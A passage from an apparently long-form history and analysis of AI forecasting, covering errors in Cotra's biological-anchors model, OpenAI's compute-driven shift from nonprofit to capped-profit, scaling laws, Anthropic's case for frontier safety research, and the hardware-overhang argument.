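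The most important reason was that Cotra had lowered her bar for a transformative model. She had imagined one that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the faster progress that followed would soon produce the rest. AI research also seemed easier to learn with short horizons, since programmers have published enormous amounts of code and a computer can check much of the work quickly. She no longer thought the first transformative models would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which had been her main reason for expecting long horizons.

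She also made several smaller changes. She gave more weight to the possibility that developers would need little more than a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain. She accounted for the possibility that profitable AI products would attract more research money, for benchmark results that had beaten forecasters' expectations, and for the cheaper computation already mentioned. Deep learning had also kept improving for another two years.

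The later median is therefore partly an answer to an easier question, so only some of the ten-year shift came from correcting the model's inputs. The input that proved most wrong, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency every 2.5 years, received little attention. A reader asked whether she still assumed that rate, since newer data suggested a doubling every year.

### What the model got wrong

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, published a successor model in which AI speeds up its own development by gradually taking over AI research. This moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043 (Alexander, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's data for the years since 2020 and its projections for the next few years.

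Effective compute grew much faster than either model assumed. The forecasts implied growth of 3.6-fold a year, while Crox's figures gave 10.7-fold, the product of a 3.6-fold increase in actual compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency. (The two 3.6s are a coincidence.) Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and chip prices, but they left out the growing length of training runs and expected algorithms to improve by 30 per cent a year instead of 200.

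They expected actual compute to grow about 2.8-fold a year (3.6 divided by 1.3). Measured in orders of magnitude, roughly three-quarters of the error in effective compute came from algorithms and one-quarter from actual compute.

Cotra based her forecast of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image recognition, which is a gain of 1.7-fold a year. She assumed a slower rate because she reasoned that researchers could work directly on improving a benchmark score but could not yet do so for a transformative task, which might also require progress on several separate problems. She wrote that she had spent less time on this component than on the other three and expected many readers to change it. Even the unadjusted figure would have given growth of only about 4.7-fold a year, less than half the measured rate. The larger mistake was using progress on an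 old and easy image-recognition target to forecast progress at the frontier.

The two rates give dates about ten years apart when applied to the gap Cotra had to cover. GPT-3 used somewhat more than 10^23 FLOP, and Alexander describes the gap to human-level AI as about twelve orders of magnitude. Effective compute would cover that gap in about 21.6 years if it grew 3.6-fold a year (0.56 orders of magnitude), or in 11.7 years if it grew 10.7-fold (1.03 orders of magnitude). Counting from GPT-3's release in 2020, the dates are roughly 2042 and 2032.

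The same calculation for each anchor, starting from GPT-3's actual compute of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, gives these waiting times:

| Anchor | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 8 | 4 |
| Short horizon | 13 | 7 |
| Genome | 18 | 10 |
| Medium horizon | 20 | 11 |
| Long horizon | 26 | 14 |
| Evolution | 31 | 17 |

At the slower rate, compute reaches the medium-horizon anchor in 2040, a decade before Cotra's median. Her model gave a later date because she expected growth to slow. The size of the economy would limit budgets, and better algorithms could reduce each anchor's compute requirement only so far.

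Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got a median of about 2030. Alexander concluded that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to what many people in the field expected by early 2026.

But the rerun tests only the growth rates, because nobody knows whether the threshold was right. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since GPT-3, GPT-6 Astra's 10^27 FLOP were equivalent to about 10^30 FLOP in 2020. That is a hundred times the lifetime anchor's median and a tenth of the short-horizon anchor's. If GPT-6 Astra did mark the arrival of AGI, as OpenAI thought probable, the medium-horizon anchor, which had the largest weight, was more than four orders of magnitude too high. However, Cotra's definition of transformative AI required economic growth of at least 20 per cent a year, which is a harder test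 than OpenAI's definition of AGI. Matthew Barnett used this point to defend her in a reply to Yudkowsky in December 2025. He thought a median of about 2050 was still reasonable for an event of that size, and gave 2045 as his own median.

### Was the method sound?

Yudkowsky had attacked the report in a long 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He did not believe that the amount of computation used by the brain or by evolution had any fixed relation to the amount an artificial system would need. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander compares this to the invention of aircraft, which people could build in 1920 but not in 1900, a change nobody could have predicted by extrapolating gradual gains in efficiency.

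Alexander replies that no such break has happened. Progress since 2020 has come from more compute and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed. He counts reasoning models, which developers introduced in 2024, as a bend in the trend and doubts that they were a new paradigm. That judgement is debatable, because reasoning models changed where developers use compute, and Cotra's model included only training compute. But an estimate cited earlier put their value at a tenfold increase in initial training compute, which is one order of magnitude out of twelve.

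Yudkowsky argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would probably discover better ones before then, so AI should arrive earlier whether or not deep learning was enough. This was a good reason to doubt the late median, but it did not supply another date. Yudkowsky has since said that the honest answer was "I don't know", and that his only prediction was that Cotra's timelines were too long. He did not always argue for short timelines. In December 2022, he guessed that AGI would not come just from scaling ChatGPT and would take "surprisingly" long.

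The blogger nostalgebraist had a different complaint, that the elaborate model rested mostly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If it continues for long enough, there will eventually be enough compute for any anchor, including evolution. Alexander replied that the model was still useful for calculating when this would happen, and that AI now seemed likely to arrive before Moore's law mattered much. Nostalgebraist also said that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image classifiers and that she had spent her time on the wrong things. This criticism, made almost in passing, turned out to identify the main error.

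The table of waiting times supports his general point. Replacing the medium-horizon anchor with the short or the long one moves the date by about six years at the slower growth rate and three or four at the faster one. Changing the growth rate moves the medium-horizon date by nine years. Cotra discussed the anchors at greatest length, especially the horizon length, but the growth rate had a larger effect on the date.

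Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in 2022 that Cotra's model was overconfident. Cotra had given the compute requirement a very wide distribution, but had entered the rates of algorithmic progress and price decline as single numbers, so the final curve did not reflect uncertainty about those rates. This helps explain why she gave human-level AI a probability of less than 10 per cent by 2030. A range of 1.3-fold to threefold a year for algorithmic progress would have made early dates considerably more likely without changing any anchor. Hobbhahn also expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, although he had two more years of data.

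Epoch AI's *Direct approach* raises the problem of testing. The combined compute requirements span more than 20 orders of magnitude, and the model forecasts only the final event, with no intermediate abilities to check it against along the way. Cotra admitted a similar weakness in 2022, saying she had not known what her framework implied for the near future. It compared models with animals, and it was unclear how well a mouse would write code if it had been bred for that.

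Karnofsky had made a more modest case for the report in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* on Cold Takes. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits. The method does better by that standard. Epoch AI projected that the largest training run would pass the median of all six anchors by 2080 even if algorithms never improved. Anyone who accepted the evolution anchor as a generous upper limit therefore had a reason to expect transformative AI this century, whatever the exact rate of progress.

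### The argument over credit

In his retrospective, Alexander gives Cotra considerable credit for seeing that compute would drive progress and that effective compute would measure it. He thinks one bad parameter made her predicted date wrong. He also thinks the anchors mattered less than critics supposed, because the extreme ones cancelled out and left an estimate close to the medium-horizon one.

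Critics of his essay replied in 2026 that averaging corrects errors only when the separate estimates are sensible. Most of the computation in the evolution anchor happens in the nervous systems of tiny worms, which have little to do with how people became intelligent. The critics saw no reason to trust the middle estimates from a method that can produce such a number.

The model could also produce almost any date, which is another difficulty for the defence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, recalls changing the parameters in Cotra's spreadsheet to values he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same framework could yield 2030 or 2050, he did not admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

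Both can be right. The framework let people see which quantities they disagreed about, and researchers could measure one of these, the rate of algorithmic progress. Once they had, Crox could correct it. But Cotra's published median was wrong about the growth rate, and a user in 2020 could not have known that Kokotajlo's inputs were better than hers.

### Did the money depend on the date?

In his 2025 post, Yudkowsky made the more serious charge that long timelines had controlled how Open Philanthropy spent its money. He recalled its staff telling him that Cotra's report represented the organisation's view, and that his Machine Intelligence Research Institute should expect funding decisions to follow from such premises. Karnofsky had also promoted the report publicly. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, he called it the forecast he found most informative, with some caveats.

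People who had been closer to the organisation disputed this. One wrote that most of its AI safety funding was aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than the reports suggested, partly because staff thought grants could do the most good there. The philosopher William MacAskill remembered people around Open Philanthropy generally expecting AI sooner than Cotra's report did. Yudkowsky had extended his charge to effective altruists in Oxford, and the philosopher Toby Ord answered with records from 2017, in which eight researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute had each written down a median date for AGI. The dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, with a median of 2034.

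Ord's figures are the best evidence in this exchange because he collected them at the time, but they concern Oxford researchers, not the people who awarded the grants. The other replies, like Yudkowsky's own account, are recollections from people with a stake in the answer.

When Cotra moved her median forecast ten years earlier, she wrote that Open Philanthropy should in theory shift money from other risks, such as pandemics, to AI. In practice this changed nothing, because a shortage of staff to find and assess grants already kept it from spending as much on AI as it wanted. She expected the main effect to be that she would be "more forceful and less sheepish" about urgency when recruiting people.

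The decision to make AI risk a priority depended even less on the exact forecast. Karnofsky had argued in 2016 that a chance of more than 10 per cent by 2036 was enough. Cotra's original model gave 15 per cent for that year, her revision gave 35, and Crox's rerun put the median several years earlier. Cotra's first forecast reached 10 per cent in about 2032, so a funder who needed ten years to prepare for that possibility had to begin almost at once, even though the median was 30 years away.

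Yudkowsky thinks this reasoning is part of the harm. He compares it to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who announces a 10 per cent chance that it will go down within a week, just as the passengers start moving towards the lifeboats. His objection is strongest for decisions about what kind of work to fund. A funder who expects AI around 2050 can pay for doctoral students and basic theory that may take 15 years to produce results, while one who expects it around 2030 needs methods that will work on systems much like today's. A small chance of early arrival justifies a programme, but how to divide the money within it depends on how likely each date is.

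## Compute forecasts as grounds for building safety-minded labs

A funder who worries about advanced AI can spread grants over many projects and see which prove useful. Founding a company to build the technology is a much larger commitment. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic justified it partly with forecasts of how much computation powerful AI would need. Their argument has four steps:

1. Powerful AI will need far more computation than anyone uses today, and so far more money.
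2. Only a few organisations will be able to pay, and they will decide how the technology develops.
3. Things will go better if some of those organisations care a great deal about safety.
4. People who care about safety should therefore raise the money and work at the frontier, on the most capable models.

A growth curve directly supports only the first step. The rest concern who makes the decisions.

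### From ideas to hardware

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and sued it in 2024. In response, OpenAI (2024) published a selection of the founders' emails, which show how their view of computation changed.

In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its research director, told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because researchers lacked key ideas. Computers might also be too slow, but he thought it was impossible to tell. He said that powerful ideas came from top people, and that massive clusters of chips were worth getting but "play a less important role".

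In June 2017 Sutskever wrote that 95 per cent of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Large clusters had previously let companies run many experiments at once but had not made any single large experiment faster, so a university laboratory could compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to run one experiment on hundreds of processors, which Sutskever said had made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger. He wanted ten times as many graphics chips within two months.

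OpenAI's own work on the video game Dota 2 provided similar evidence. Brockman later testified that the first Dota program ran on 16 processor cores, and that each week the team doubled the number of cores and the program became twice as good. The team expected the gains to peter out, but, he said, "it never did" (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

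In a longer email that July, Sutskever compared AI research to particle physics, in which cleverness can't make up for an accelerator that is too small. He still thought several key ideas were missing, such as how a system could use what it learned about one thing to learn another. In 2016 he had treated ideas as the main shortage and hardware as a help, but he now expected researchers to find the missing ideas if they had enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in seven to ten days. He thought longer experiments were too hard to keep in one's head and improve.

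### How the 2017 predictions turned out

Sutskever put dates on most of his predictions, so they are easy to grade.

| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI solves one-against-one Dota | July 2017 | A month late: its program beat the best players in August |
| A robot hand solves a Rubik's cube, spins a pen or rotates two balls | December 2017 | Apparently late: OpenAI was still planning to release its demonstrations a year after that |
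| OpenAI completely solves adversarial examples, images altered to fool a network | August 2017 | Wrong |
| Robotics is "completely solved" | July 2020 | Wrong |
| AI proves a long-standing open theorem | July 2020 | Years late |
| AI consistently wins programming competitions | July 2020 | About five years late |
| Convincing chatbots exist, though none passes the Turing test | July 2020 | Roughly right, with GPT-3 |
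| Deep-learning hardware speeds up tenfold a year | 2021 to 2022 | Wrong by a factor of more than a thousand |
| An overnight experiment has a real chance of producing AGI, given the right algorithm | July 2021 at the earliest | Wrong for that date |
| Researchers find that algorithm | 2023 to 2025 | About a year late, if GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI |
| AGI needs less than $10 billion in hardware | No date | Depends on what counts |

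The prediction about hardware speed matters most, because Sutskever based his date for AGI on it. He argued that new chips would exploit the natural parallelism of neural networks, so the speed-up would not depend on smaller transistors. Tenfold annual growth for four to five years would have made hardware 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled their speed at 16-bit arithmetic about every 1.43 years, which gives only a 7- to 11-fold gain over four to five years.

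If he had been right, one night's computation would have been enormous. Suppose that each of the 5,000 graphics chips he wanted performed about 10^13 operations a second, a typical speed for a leading chip of the time. Successors 10,000 times faster, running at full speed for twelve hours, would have performed

5,000 × 10^13 × 10^4 × 43,200 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, which took OpenAI 90 to 100 days. OpenAI did not regard GPT-4 as AGI, so even if the hardware forecast had been correct, Sutskever would not have reached his goal with the algorithms of 2023. He had allowed for this by adding two to four years to find the right algorithm, so his overall date for AGI looks much better than the hardware forecast it was based on.

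He was also wrong about the method, although the belief that more computation would help held up. He expected AGI to come from agents competing with one another in simulated worlds, where each improvement by one agent makes the task harder for the others. Brockman called this a "credible path" in January 2018. OpenAI instead reached GPT-6 Astra through language models, which start by learning to predict text. In 2016, Sutskever had written that the field was "doing pretty badly with language".

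The $10 billion estimate is harder to judge. Brockman testified that OpenAI's computing costs rose from about $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says*, 2026), which is about 1,700-fold growth in nine years, or 2.3-fold a year. OpenAI was aiming to spend roughly $600 billion on computing through 2030 (The Standard, *OpenAI projects US$50 billion spending on computing power this year*, 2026). By July it had raised that target to $856 billion (Stan, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026).

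These totals include the cost of serving customers and of failed experiments. The hardware for one training run costs much less. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 graphics chips, which would have cost about $5 billion at an assumed $50,000 each, including servers and networking. Sutskever may therefore have been right about the cost of the machine that trains an AGI, but he greatly underestimated what a company would spend before building one.

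### Why a charity looked too small

Sutskever's immediate request in July 2017 was to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, at a cost of up to $12 million plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the following year. A charity could raise that much, and the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors in total, according to an earlier post by OpenAI (2024). The founders turned to investors because they expected costs to keep rising exponentially. They had spent early 2017 calculating how much compute AGI might require, and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year.

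The July email also contained a plan to get ahead of competitors. The start-up Cerebras was designing an AI processor that Sutskever considered far ahead of anything else OpenAI could get, and he wanted exclusive access to it as part of an "overwhelming hardware advantage". The next day Brockman and Musk discussed merging with Cerebras. Brockman reported that they then discussed OpenAI's legal structure, and that Musk said a nonprofit had been the right choice at first but might not be any longer. A week later Brockman proposed three stages: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018, and eventually a government project, dated "??".

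Musk called the Dota victory in August "the triggering event" for the next step. The founders negotiated for six weeks. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control of the board. Brockman and Sutskever refused in September, telling him that the arrangement could give him absolute control over AGI.

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces Brockman's notes from that November. He thought OpenAI would need at most $150 million in 2018, and wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". The long-term target was $10 billion. By Brockman's account, Musk warned him that donors who saw that number would "run to the hills". In January 2018 the founders considered raising the money by selling a new digital currency, but dropped the idea within weeks. Musk left in February, and that December he wrote to the others that OpenAI "needs billions per year immediately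 or forget it".

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a capped-profit company under its nonprofit's control. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that. The board could also cancel all the equity if safety required it. Altman later told Musk that he and his colleagues had seen no other way to raise enough capital and still "give the AGI to humanity". OpenAI has since become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and a nonprofit controls it.

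OpenAI did not merge with Cerebras, but in January 2026 it agreed to use 750 megawatts of the company's computing power. People familiar with the contract valued it at more than $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). That is more than Sutskever had expected to need for all the hardware behind AGI.

The mistaken hardware forecast would have led OpenAI to underestimate the money it needed, not overestimate it. If chips had become ten times faster every year at a constant price, a computer that cost $10 billion in 2017 would have cost $1 million four years later, and a charity could have bought it. Performance per dollar actually doubled about every two years, which would have cut the price only to $2.5 billion, so slow hardware progress strengthened the case for finding investors. The fast forecast mainly supported the case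 for acting quickly, because AGI would have been close and rivals would have had the same cheap chips.

### Other reasons for the change

Most of the evidence comes from people fighting a lawsuit. OpenAI chose which emails to publish and redacted parts of them, while Musk's lawyers quoted the passages from Brockman's journal that hurt Brockman most. The trial, held in Oakland in April and May 2026, did not settle which account was right. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), an advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict. The jury did not rule on the accusations, as The Decoder (2026) notes, and Musk said he would appeal.

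The witnesses also had a lot of money at stake, with Brockman's shares worth about $30 billion and Sutskever's about $7 billion. Sutskever's testimony may be somewhat more reliable, because he had left to found a competitor and parts of his testimony helped Musk. He still gave computation as the reason for the change. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes him telling the jury that "to make progress in AI, you need a big computer". WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that he compared the effect of more computing to "the difference between an ant and a cat".

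The emails are better evidence than the testimony because the founders wrote them before they fell out. Musk suggested a for-profit company with a parallel nonprofit as early as November 2015, but the talks that led to the change began in July 2017, a month after Sutskever's email about the need for more compute. Musk insisted in 2018 that donations would not be enough, although in 2026 it was in his interest to say that they would have been.

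Besides computation, the founders were motivated by competition with DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. The correspondence mentions this competition from early on. In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, and he advised overestimating competitors. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. This fear was tied to computation because how much hardware OpenAI needed depended on how much Google had. Sutskever estimated that Google's main AI group had about 100,000 graphics chips.

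The question of control affected the negotiations even more directly. The founders agreed that they needed investors but failed to reach a deal because they could not agree on who would be in charge. Brockman and Sutskever also told Altman that they did not understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him.

There is also good evidence that personal gain was a motive. In his journal that September, Brockman wrote "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", a line that Fortune (2026) describes as part of Musk's most damaging exhibit. In a letter to Musk the same month, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and had neglected the question of control because they expected their shares to be good enough.

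The forecast explains why OpenAI looked beyond donors, but it did not determine what kind of company the founders built. For example, they could have raised capital for a company in which they held no shares, or joined a larger organisation. Musk proposed making Tesla the parent company, but according to OpenAI, the team did not want to work there.

### What the money bought

In March 2017, before Sutskever's two emails, Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky received a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance through the partnership, rather than from the money. It also disclosed that two of its technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI.

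Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was a cheaper version of the same strategy. Open Philanthropy only needed to believe that OpenAI was likely to become important, whatever AGI turned out to cost. The grant made up more than a fifth of all the donations that the OpenAI nonprofit raised. But any influence that came from this share would shrink as OpenAI's budget grew, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021.

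Microsoft's experience with OpenAI counts against the claim that safety-minded founders can raise vast sums and remain in charge. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company first helped OpenAI with discounted computing, but could no longer afford to "once the bill started going up". It then invested for a return. In 2022 Nadella complained in an email that it made no sense to spend so much "and not have control of destiny". In early 2023 he urged Altman to start selling ChatGPT subscriptions soon.

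The nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 candidates for the new board and rejected at least two of them, although he described this as offering suggestions. The old board had the legal power to remove Altman but not the practical power to keep him out, much of which lay with OpenAI's staff and with Microsoft, which paid for the computers.

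Brockman had also expected the expansion to bring progress on safety. In January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI was on course to solve safety "at least in broad strokes" within three years. In 2023 the company was still setting up a team to work on controlling future systems. Sutskever helped lead the team, and OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, shortly after he left.

### Scaling laws

A group at OpenAI that included Dario Amodei and the physicist Jared Kaplan gave the case for scale a firmer basis. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers, from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, on different amounts of text. They measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. When a developer chooses the best model size for each budget, the loss follows a power law:

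loss ≈ (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.05

C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used 3,640, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.76. That loss corresponds to the same average uncertainty as a choice among e^1.76, or 5.8, equally likely tokens. A thousand times more compute multiplies the loss by 1,000^(−0.05), or 0.71, which reduces it to 1.25, equivalent to a choice among 3.5 tokens.

Because the exponent is so small, each improvement takes far more compute than the one before. A tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 11 per cent, and halving it takes about a millionfold increase. But the results lay close to a straight line on logarithmic scales over many orders of magnitude, so a developer could estimate the loss of a very large training run from a series of small ones.

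The scaling law relates compute to performance, while OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time describes how quickly compute grew as a result of what people chose to spend and how fast chips improved. The scaling law doesn't specify when compute will grow, so it can hold even if spending stops tomorrow and nobody trains models with more compute. Forecasting how good models will be in 2028 requires both the scaling law and the compute trend.

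A compute forecast and a scaling law together still do not predict what a model can do. A loss of 1.25 measures how well a model predicts text, and the formula does not show whether that model can run a laboratory. Kaplan and colleagues also expected the simple law to fail eventually. They calculated that two of their formulas would contradict each other at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, only about three times the compute used to train GPT-3, although they considered that figure very uncertain. In 2022 DeepMind researchers fitted a different formula, with a floor below which loss cannot fall. It changed the best use of a compute budget, favoring more training text for each parameter, but loss still fell predictably as compute increased.

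### Anthropic's forecast

Amodei, Kaplan and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. They disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety and distrusted Altman, but a compute forecast influenced the timing. In her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao quotes one of those who left as saying that scaling laws meant the requirements for training leading models would keep "going up and up and up", so anyone who wanted to start a competitor was "on a clock".

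Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out the company's reasoning. Its founders had noticed in the mid-2010s that larger systems were consistently smarter, and then that the compute behind the largest models was growing tenfold a year. Scaling laws made the relationship between scale and performance precise and partly justified the expense of training GPT-3. In 2019 the founders still thought that certain "walls", such as logical reasoning, long-term memory and handling images as well as text, might stop progress. By 2023 AI systems had overcome several of them, and most of the staff had become increasingly convinced that rapid progress would continue. Training still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, so spending had plenty of room to grow.

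Anthropic did not extrapolate the tenfold rate. A footnote estimates that the best models of 2023 used about 50 times GPT-3's compute, and that the largest models might use about 1,000 times more within five years. A thousandfold increase in five years is 1,000^(1/5), or about fourfold a year. The calculation can be compared with actual training runs:

- Fifty times GPT-3's compute is about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI released GPT-4 six days after Anthropic's post, and Epoch AI's estimate for it is 2.1 × 10^25.
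- By September 2026, three and a half years later, growth at Anthropic's rate would have been about 130-fold, which gives 2 × 10^27 FLOP.
- GPT-6 Astra used nearly 10^27, about half as much. The record was therefore about six months behind the forecast.
- The full thousandfold rise would require a run of 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP by March 2028. Compute would have to grow more than sixfold a year from GPT-6 Astra to get there. At the current trend of fivefold a year, the total increase would be about 700-fold.

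That is a good forecast by the standards of this field. Tenfold annual growth from the same starting point would have produced about a 3,000-fold increase by September 2026, and the actual increase was about 60-fold.

The step from compute to ability was much less exact. Anthropic attributed most of GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2 to a roughly 250-fold increase in compute. It reasoned that a thousandfold increase should bring an even larger jump, one that "feels to many of us" as though it could lead to human-level performance on most tasks. Anthropic admitted that this was intuition and that most internal disagreement concerned this point. The estimate was conservative because it ignored improvements in algorithms.

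Anthropic accordingly concluded only that the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade was more than 10 per cent. It warned that the whole picture might be "completely wrongheaded" and that its own work might bias it. Three and a half years later, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as probably marking the arrival of AGI, which makes 10 per cent look too low. A probability of that size was enough to justify the serious research and planning that Anthropic asked of everyone else, and Karnofsky had argued from the same number in 2016. That probability does not by itself justify founding a company that trains the most powerful models.

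### Does safety research need the frontier?

For that, Anthropic relied on a separate argument about research. It believed that safety researchers learn mainly from experiments, and gave several reasons why the experiments must use large models:

- The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. In one, called debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges. In another, constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.
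- Researchers need to see how a method's results change as models grow, because they want to protect people from future models.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will have to come from large models.

Anthropic believed that a safety organisation had to develop frontier models itself, because its researchers would need to retrain models and examine their internal workings, which paid access to another company's model did not allow.

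The scientific part of this argument is strong and does not depend on any growth rate. If abilities change with scale, results from small models may not apply to larger ones. The organisational part is weaker, because people can study a model's internals without having trained it. Anyone can download an open model and do both kinds of work on it, and by 2025 even small open models were only about a year behind the frontier. Developers could also give outside researchers access to their models, or governments could require them to. Anthropic had fewer alternatives when it made this argument in early 2023, because open models were much weaker and no government required such access. Even a one-year lag also matters if the most serious problems appear first in the newest systems.

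Growth in compute makes this strategy more expensive each year. At a growth rate of 3.5-fold a year, a lab that could train a frontier model for $10 million would need more than $5 billion five years later. Donors rarely give that much, so the lab must sell its models. In April 2023, as TechCrunch reported, Anthropic told prospective investors that it planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute.

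Anthropic wrote that it had to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude publicly once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

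The company also planned for the possibility that AI safety is close to impossible, in which case it would "sound the alarm" and perhaps help to halt AI progress. A frontier lab would have the best evidence for such a warning, but it would also have investors, customers and thousands of employees who stood to lose if anyone acted on it. This part of the plan becomes harder as the budget implied by the compute forecast grows.

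### Did the forecasters cause the trend?

Moore's law is a precedent for a forecast that helps to fulfil itself. Chip makers came to treat it as a schedule. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps that set out what equipment suppliers would need to deliver and when. A company that planned for slower progress could expect its rivals to overtake it.

Critics say OpenAI and the people who later founded Anthropic did something similar. According to Hao, staff called the compute trend "OpenAI's Law", and when Microsoft was about to supply a machine with 10,000 graphics chips, Amodei wanted to use all of them at once for GPT-3. At the time, a few dozen chips counted as a lot. Some colleagues doubted it would work, and others wanted to scale up more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible but delay its release to allow time to make it safe. OpenAI began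 selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020.

In its account of its history, Anthropic credits scaling laws with helping to justify the cost of GPT-3, which supports part of this criticism. The people who measured these laws acted on them and also published them, so others could use them too.

The history of large training runs suggests that publishing the chart had little effect by itself. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo Zero, the highest point on the chart, before OpenAI published it. In the two years after publication, the compute used in the largest known training run barely doubled, so if competitors were trying to follow the 3.4-month doubling trend, they fell behind it almost immediately.

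Finished models had more influence than forecasts. Hao reports that GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into language models, and that researchers at Meta asked for the same but could not convince their managers. Jeff Dean, who led Google's research division, proposed pooling computing power to train one giant model, but executives agreed only after ChatGPT alarmed them. Chinese companies also began investing heavily only after ChatGPT's release.

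The labs usually reply that someone else would have scaled up anyway. Sutskever estimated that Google had more than a hundred times as many graphics chips as OpenAI in 2017. Google's researchers had also invented the transformer, and the company had already used a hundred times the normal amount of compute to search for one network design. Nothing technical prevented it from training something like GPT-3.

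Hao doubts that the money would have followed. She concludes that no other company, even in Silicon Valley, put unlimited sums into scaling before ChatGPT, and that doing so took OpenAI's combination of wealthy founders, ideology and fundraising skill. Her account fits trial testimony from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who said that most people at Microsoft had been "very skeptical" of OpenAI's claims when it decided to invest. But Scott was also looking for a way to compete with Google in AI research, which suggests that a rich company might have made the same decision for other reasons.

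Both sides could be right, since scaling may have been inevitable in the long run and still have come several years early. Nobody can measure how early it came, but even a short delay could have been valuable. In the earlier illustration, preparation takes ten years, while a dangerous system arrives after 6.7 years at the realised doubling time of eight months. A two-year delay would close more than half of that gap if people used the time to prepare. Some OpenAI staff thought a delay might do harm instead, because chips would keep improving in the meantime and leave a stock of unused computing power.

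## The claim that delay stores up a sudden jump

The OpenAI staff who thought a delay might do harm worried about a hardware overhang, a stock of unused computing power that would let AI capability jump once someone used it. In 2014 people cited the idea as a reason to be wary of faster chips, but by 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was using it to argue for building advanced AI sooner.

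### How a warning about chips became a case for speed

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, imagined chips improving at the pace of Moore's law while the software for general intelligence proved very hard to write. By the time someone wrote it, cheap hardware would be everywhere, and AIs copied onto it would soon outnumber people. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had made the same point in 2012. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) describes the alternative, in which the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so the first powerful AI stays rare.

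As noted in earlier chapters, Cotra assumed that a human-level model would need about 10^16 operations a second, which ten H100 chips can perform at full speed. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s, so they could run about two million such models at once.

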